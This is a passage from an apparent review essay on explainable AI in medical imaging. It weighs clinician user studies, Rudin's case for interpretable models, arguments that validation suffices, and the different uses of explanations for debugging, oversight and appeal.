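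Smaller studies have had mixed results. Six radiologists used *Proto-Caps*, a prototype model that also scores attributes of lung nodules. Its explanations made them more accurate when the model was right and tended to mislead them when it was wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, explanations of wrong predictions may have had the opposite effect on clinicians who diagnosed genetic syndromes from faces. Their confidence fell more after a wrong prediction if it came with an explanation (by 0.154 instead of 0.056), but the standard errors were large. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the accuracy of three radiologists rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with Grad-CAM heatmaps, but they had already read the same scans without the heatmaps.

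### Earlier experiments and reviews

Early experiments tested whether people can spot a classifier's shortcut. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who knew machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

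Later results were less encouraging. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that participants mostly relied on a model's predictions, not its heatmaps, to judge whether it was defective. A follow-up in 2022 found that heatmaps did little to reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, especially one with no visible location, such as background blur. Snow was an easy case because it is visible, has a name and obviously has nothing to do with the animal.

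*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea with 457 clinicians, who judged the causes of acute respiratory failure. Deliberately biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points compared with no AI. When the predictions came with image explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss to argue that transparency can be counterproductive. However, the experiment shows that explanations failed to prevent the harm, not that they added to it.

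*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice from multimodal AI, found a similar pattern. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice that they overrode (40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them).

The format of an explanation can also affect how well experts perform. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations of features in the image they were reading than with comparisons to prototypes. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence, so asking doctors which format they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

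Most studies do not measure what happens when the AI is wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviewed research involving clinicians and found a positive effect on decisions in 23 of 34 studies. Only six studies measured safety, with two positive results, two negative, one mixed and one neutral. Of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, 15 did not mention explainability and none tested whether explanations changed a clinician's decision.

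### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases.
2. In high-stakes decisions, people cannot afford to rely on an explanation that may be wrong about the case in front of them.
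3. For many problems, an interpretable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. Developers should therefore use interpretable models for such decisions.

The argument's first step is too general. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that a post hoc explanation can be true but incomplete. For example, "the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 if grey covers this patch" is a fact about how the model handles one image, and it may not hold for others. Rudin's criticism applies better to a heatmap or written reason presented as the whole basis of an answer.

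The claim about accuracy matters most for large vision models. Rudin's strongest examples use tables of data, such as criminal records, where each column already has a meaning, unlike a pixel. For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks, whose encoders remain opaque. Concept bottlenecks can come within half a percentage point of an ordinary linear probe's accuracy, but they also have an opaque encoder, and their concept scores may leak information. No one has shown that a model can be both interpretable throughout and as versatile as CLIP or DINOv3.

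Someone who agrees with Rudin can reply that a hospital trying to detect collapsed lungs does not need a versatile model. Zhang and Metaxas wrote in 2023 that clinics still mainly used task-specific models, and that general systems needed more computation and often lacked the required accuracy. Segment Anything, for instance, did poorly on the pancreas and spine without further tuning. General models have improved since then, but the hospital could compare one with a specialised interpretable model before choosing.

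*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy* describes a model that adds up evidence from small patches of a retinal photograph and draws boxes around the patches that contribute most. Each patch's contribution depends only on that patch, unlike in a ViT. The network that scores the patches is still hard to interpret. Three of the six ophthalmologists in the user study also co-wrote the paper.

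People may over-rely on a model even when its built-in explanation is faithful. *Proto-Caps* is interpretable in Rudin's sense, at least in its last steps, but it still made radiologists more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

### Transparent but still hard to understand

Sokol and Vogt accept that transparency is necessary for understanding a model but deny that it is sufficient. They use the definition

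Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context),

which means that someone has to draw conclusions from what the model reveals, using what they know about the situation. People can do this badly even with a simple model. When asked for the most important feature in a decision tree, they tend to name the one at the top, which is not always right.

One of their examples, a linear model with few weights whose inputs are complex embeddings, closely resembles the hospital's linear probe. They also cite the old finding that people can keep about seven items in mind. A concept bottleneck with ten thousand concepts far exceeds that, so someone has to select which concepts to show users, and whoever does so is producing an explanation after the fact.

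Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanations must leave out more as models gain parameters, because people can absorb only so much information. This rules out a complete account of a large model, but a single decision may depend on very little. If a model with 22 billion weights detects pneumonia by relying on a mark from the scanner, one sentence can state the most important fact about it. A larger number of weights makes that fact harder to discover but doesn't necessarily make the explanation longer.

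### The argument that validation is enough

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) compares diagnostic software with medical treatments, which doctors often use without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still not fully clear. Theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that if trials are a better guide than theories for drugs, tested accuracy can be enough for diagnostic software, and that a general requirement of explainability could deprive patients of more accurate tools.

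One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, while most tests of image models measure accuracy on stored images. The experiments with doctors also show that a model's accuracy differs from that of the people who use it. A test of the model alone would have missed the effect of GPT-4V's written reasons on lay people. Validation should therefore cover the model, its explanations and its users together.

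The amount of testing is also a problem for a general model. If a model makes no errors on n independent test images, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent at that confidence takes about 300 images with no errors. A hospital that wants this assurance for one disease, on each combination of five scanners and four age groups, needs 20 × 300 = 6,000 scans. A model that reports 50 findings needs 300,000 scans if each finding requires its own. A chat model that answers any question about a scan has no complete list of tasks to test.

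London proposes limiting each system to the tasks it has been validated for. This works well for a linear probe that detects collapsed lungs, even one built on a general-purpose encoder. It works less well for a chat model, because the restriction removes much of the reason for using one, and users can easily ignore it. A new scanner or a new group of patients can also make an old validation misleading without anyone noticing.

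### False reassurance about individual patients

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) also recommends validation, but for a different reason. A heatmap does not show what the model found, so doctors assume that it found what they would have looked for. They cannot check this for the patient in front of them, so the explanation reassures them without good reason. The paper concludes that hospitals should demand rigorous tests on varied groups of patients, and that explanations are more useful to developers and auditors who study a model's general behaviour.

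The results for lay people, from a study that Ghassemi also co-wrote, support this argument. The results for experts are mixed. When *Proto-Caps* was wrong, its explanations tended to mislead the radiologists who used it. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when shown the list of five diagnoses than when shown the plain diagnosis, but no more often when shown step-by-step reasoning.

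Validation has a similar limitation for individual patients. If a model is right about 95 per cent of similar scans, a doctor still does not know whether this scan is among the other 5 per cent. The accuracy figure is less misleading than a heatmap, which appears to be about this patient, because the figure clearly describes a group of scans. But the figure gives the doctor nothing to check on the scan itself.

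### What defenders of explanation can answer

Defenders of explanations can point to faults that explanations have helped to find. In the COVID-19 experiment with PubMedCLIP, comparing images from different sources was enough to expose the errors, but tracing them to writing on the scans required an explanation. For CLIP and the truck logos, an explanation led to a repair that removed nearly all of the loss. An explanation can therefore suggest what to fix after validation has shown that something is wrong.

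Explanations can also help people appeal a decision. A patient who knows only that a system is right 95 per cent of the time has nothing specific to dispute, but if she learns that it relied on an old scar, she can challenge that.

The case that explanations help assign responsibility is weaker. If a probe learned from the hospital's own scans to recognise chest drains, the fault lies with the hospital, and if the encoder ignores a certain kind of lesion, it may lie with the supplier. An explanation could help people tell these cases apart, but a wrong one would lead them to blame the wrong party. A hospital could also use the heatmap to shift blame to the radiologist, by arguing that she saw it and should have noticed the error. Legislators can make someone liable whether or not anyone can explain the error, as they often do for defective products.

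Little research has examined these benefits for the largest medical models. *A Survey on Trustworthiness in Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Shi, Rezai and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 entries on medical foundation models in its tables. Only eight deal with explainability, and none of those eight concern outlining organs or answering medical questions.

### Debugging, oversight and appeal

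Much of this disagreement comes from treating explanations as if they had only one purpose. Ghassemi and colleagues mainly criticise doctors' use of explanations when treating patients, while most of the successes come from researchers using them to find faults in models.

| Purpose | User | Time and material | What the explanation must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developer or auditor | Days or weeks, many images | Reveal what the model relies on across cases |
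| Oversight in use | Doctor or driver | Seconds or minutes, one case | Help the user tell right answers from wrong ones |
| Appeal | Person affected, or their expert | Weeks, one decision | State the actual reasons and what would have changed the result |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly distinguishes between users. An endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is, a pathologist needs evidence in the tissue, and a patient needs plain language. The paper recommends trials that compare a prediction alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and a measure of uncertainty.

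Suppose the hospital's software for collapsed lungs has learned to look for chest drains, and its heatmaps are faithful. A developer might look at 200 flagged scans and find that the highest score is on a drain in 120 of them. She can then edit the drains out of those scans and check whether the software still flags the edited versions. The heatmaps work well for this purpose, and it doesn't matter that studying them takes her a day.

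A radiologist with one flagged scan, however, would have no reason to doubt a bright area at the drain, because the drain lies close to the collapsed lung. A warning that the software is unreliable on patients without a drain might help her more. In a car, even a clear explanation would come too late, because at 120 kilometres per hour the driver covers 33 metres every second. Engineers could still use the explanation after a crash.

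If software relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, the patient most likely to appeal is one whose collapsed lung it missed because he had no drain. Even a faithful heatmap cannot mark the missing drain, because it scores only what is in the picture. The patient needs an explanation such as "the software would have flagged this scan if it had shown a drain", which the hospital can give only if a developer has already found the fault.
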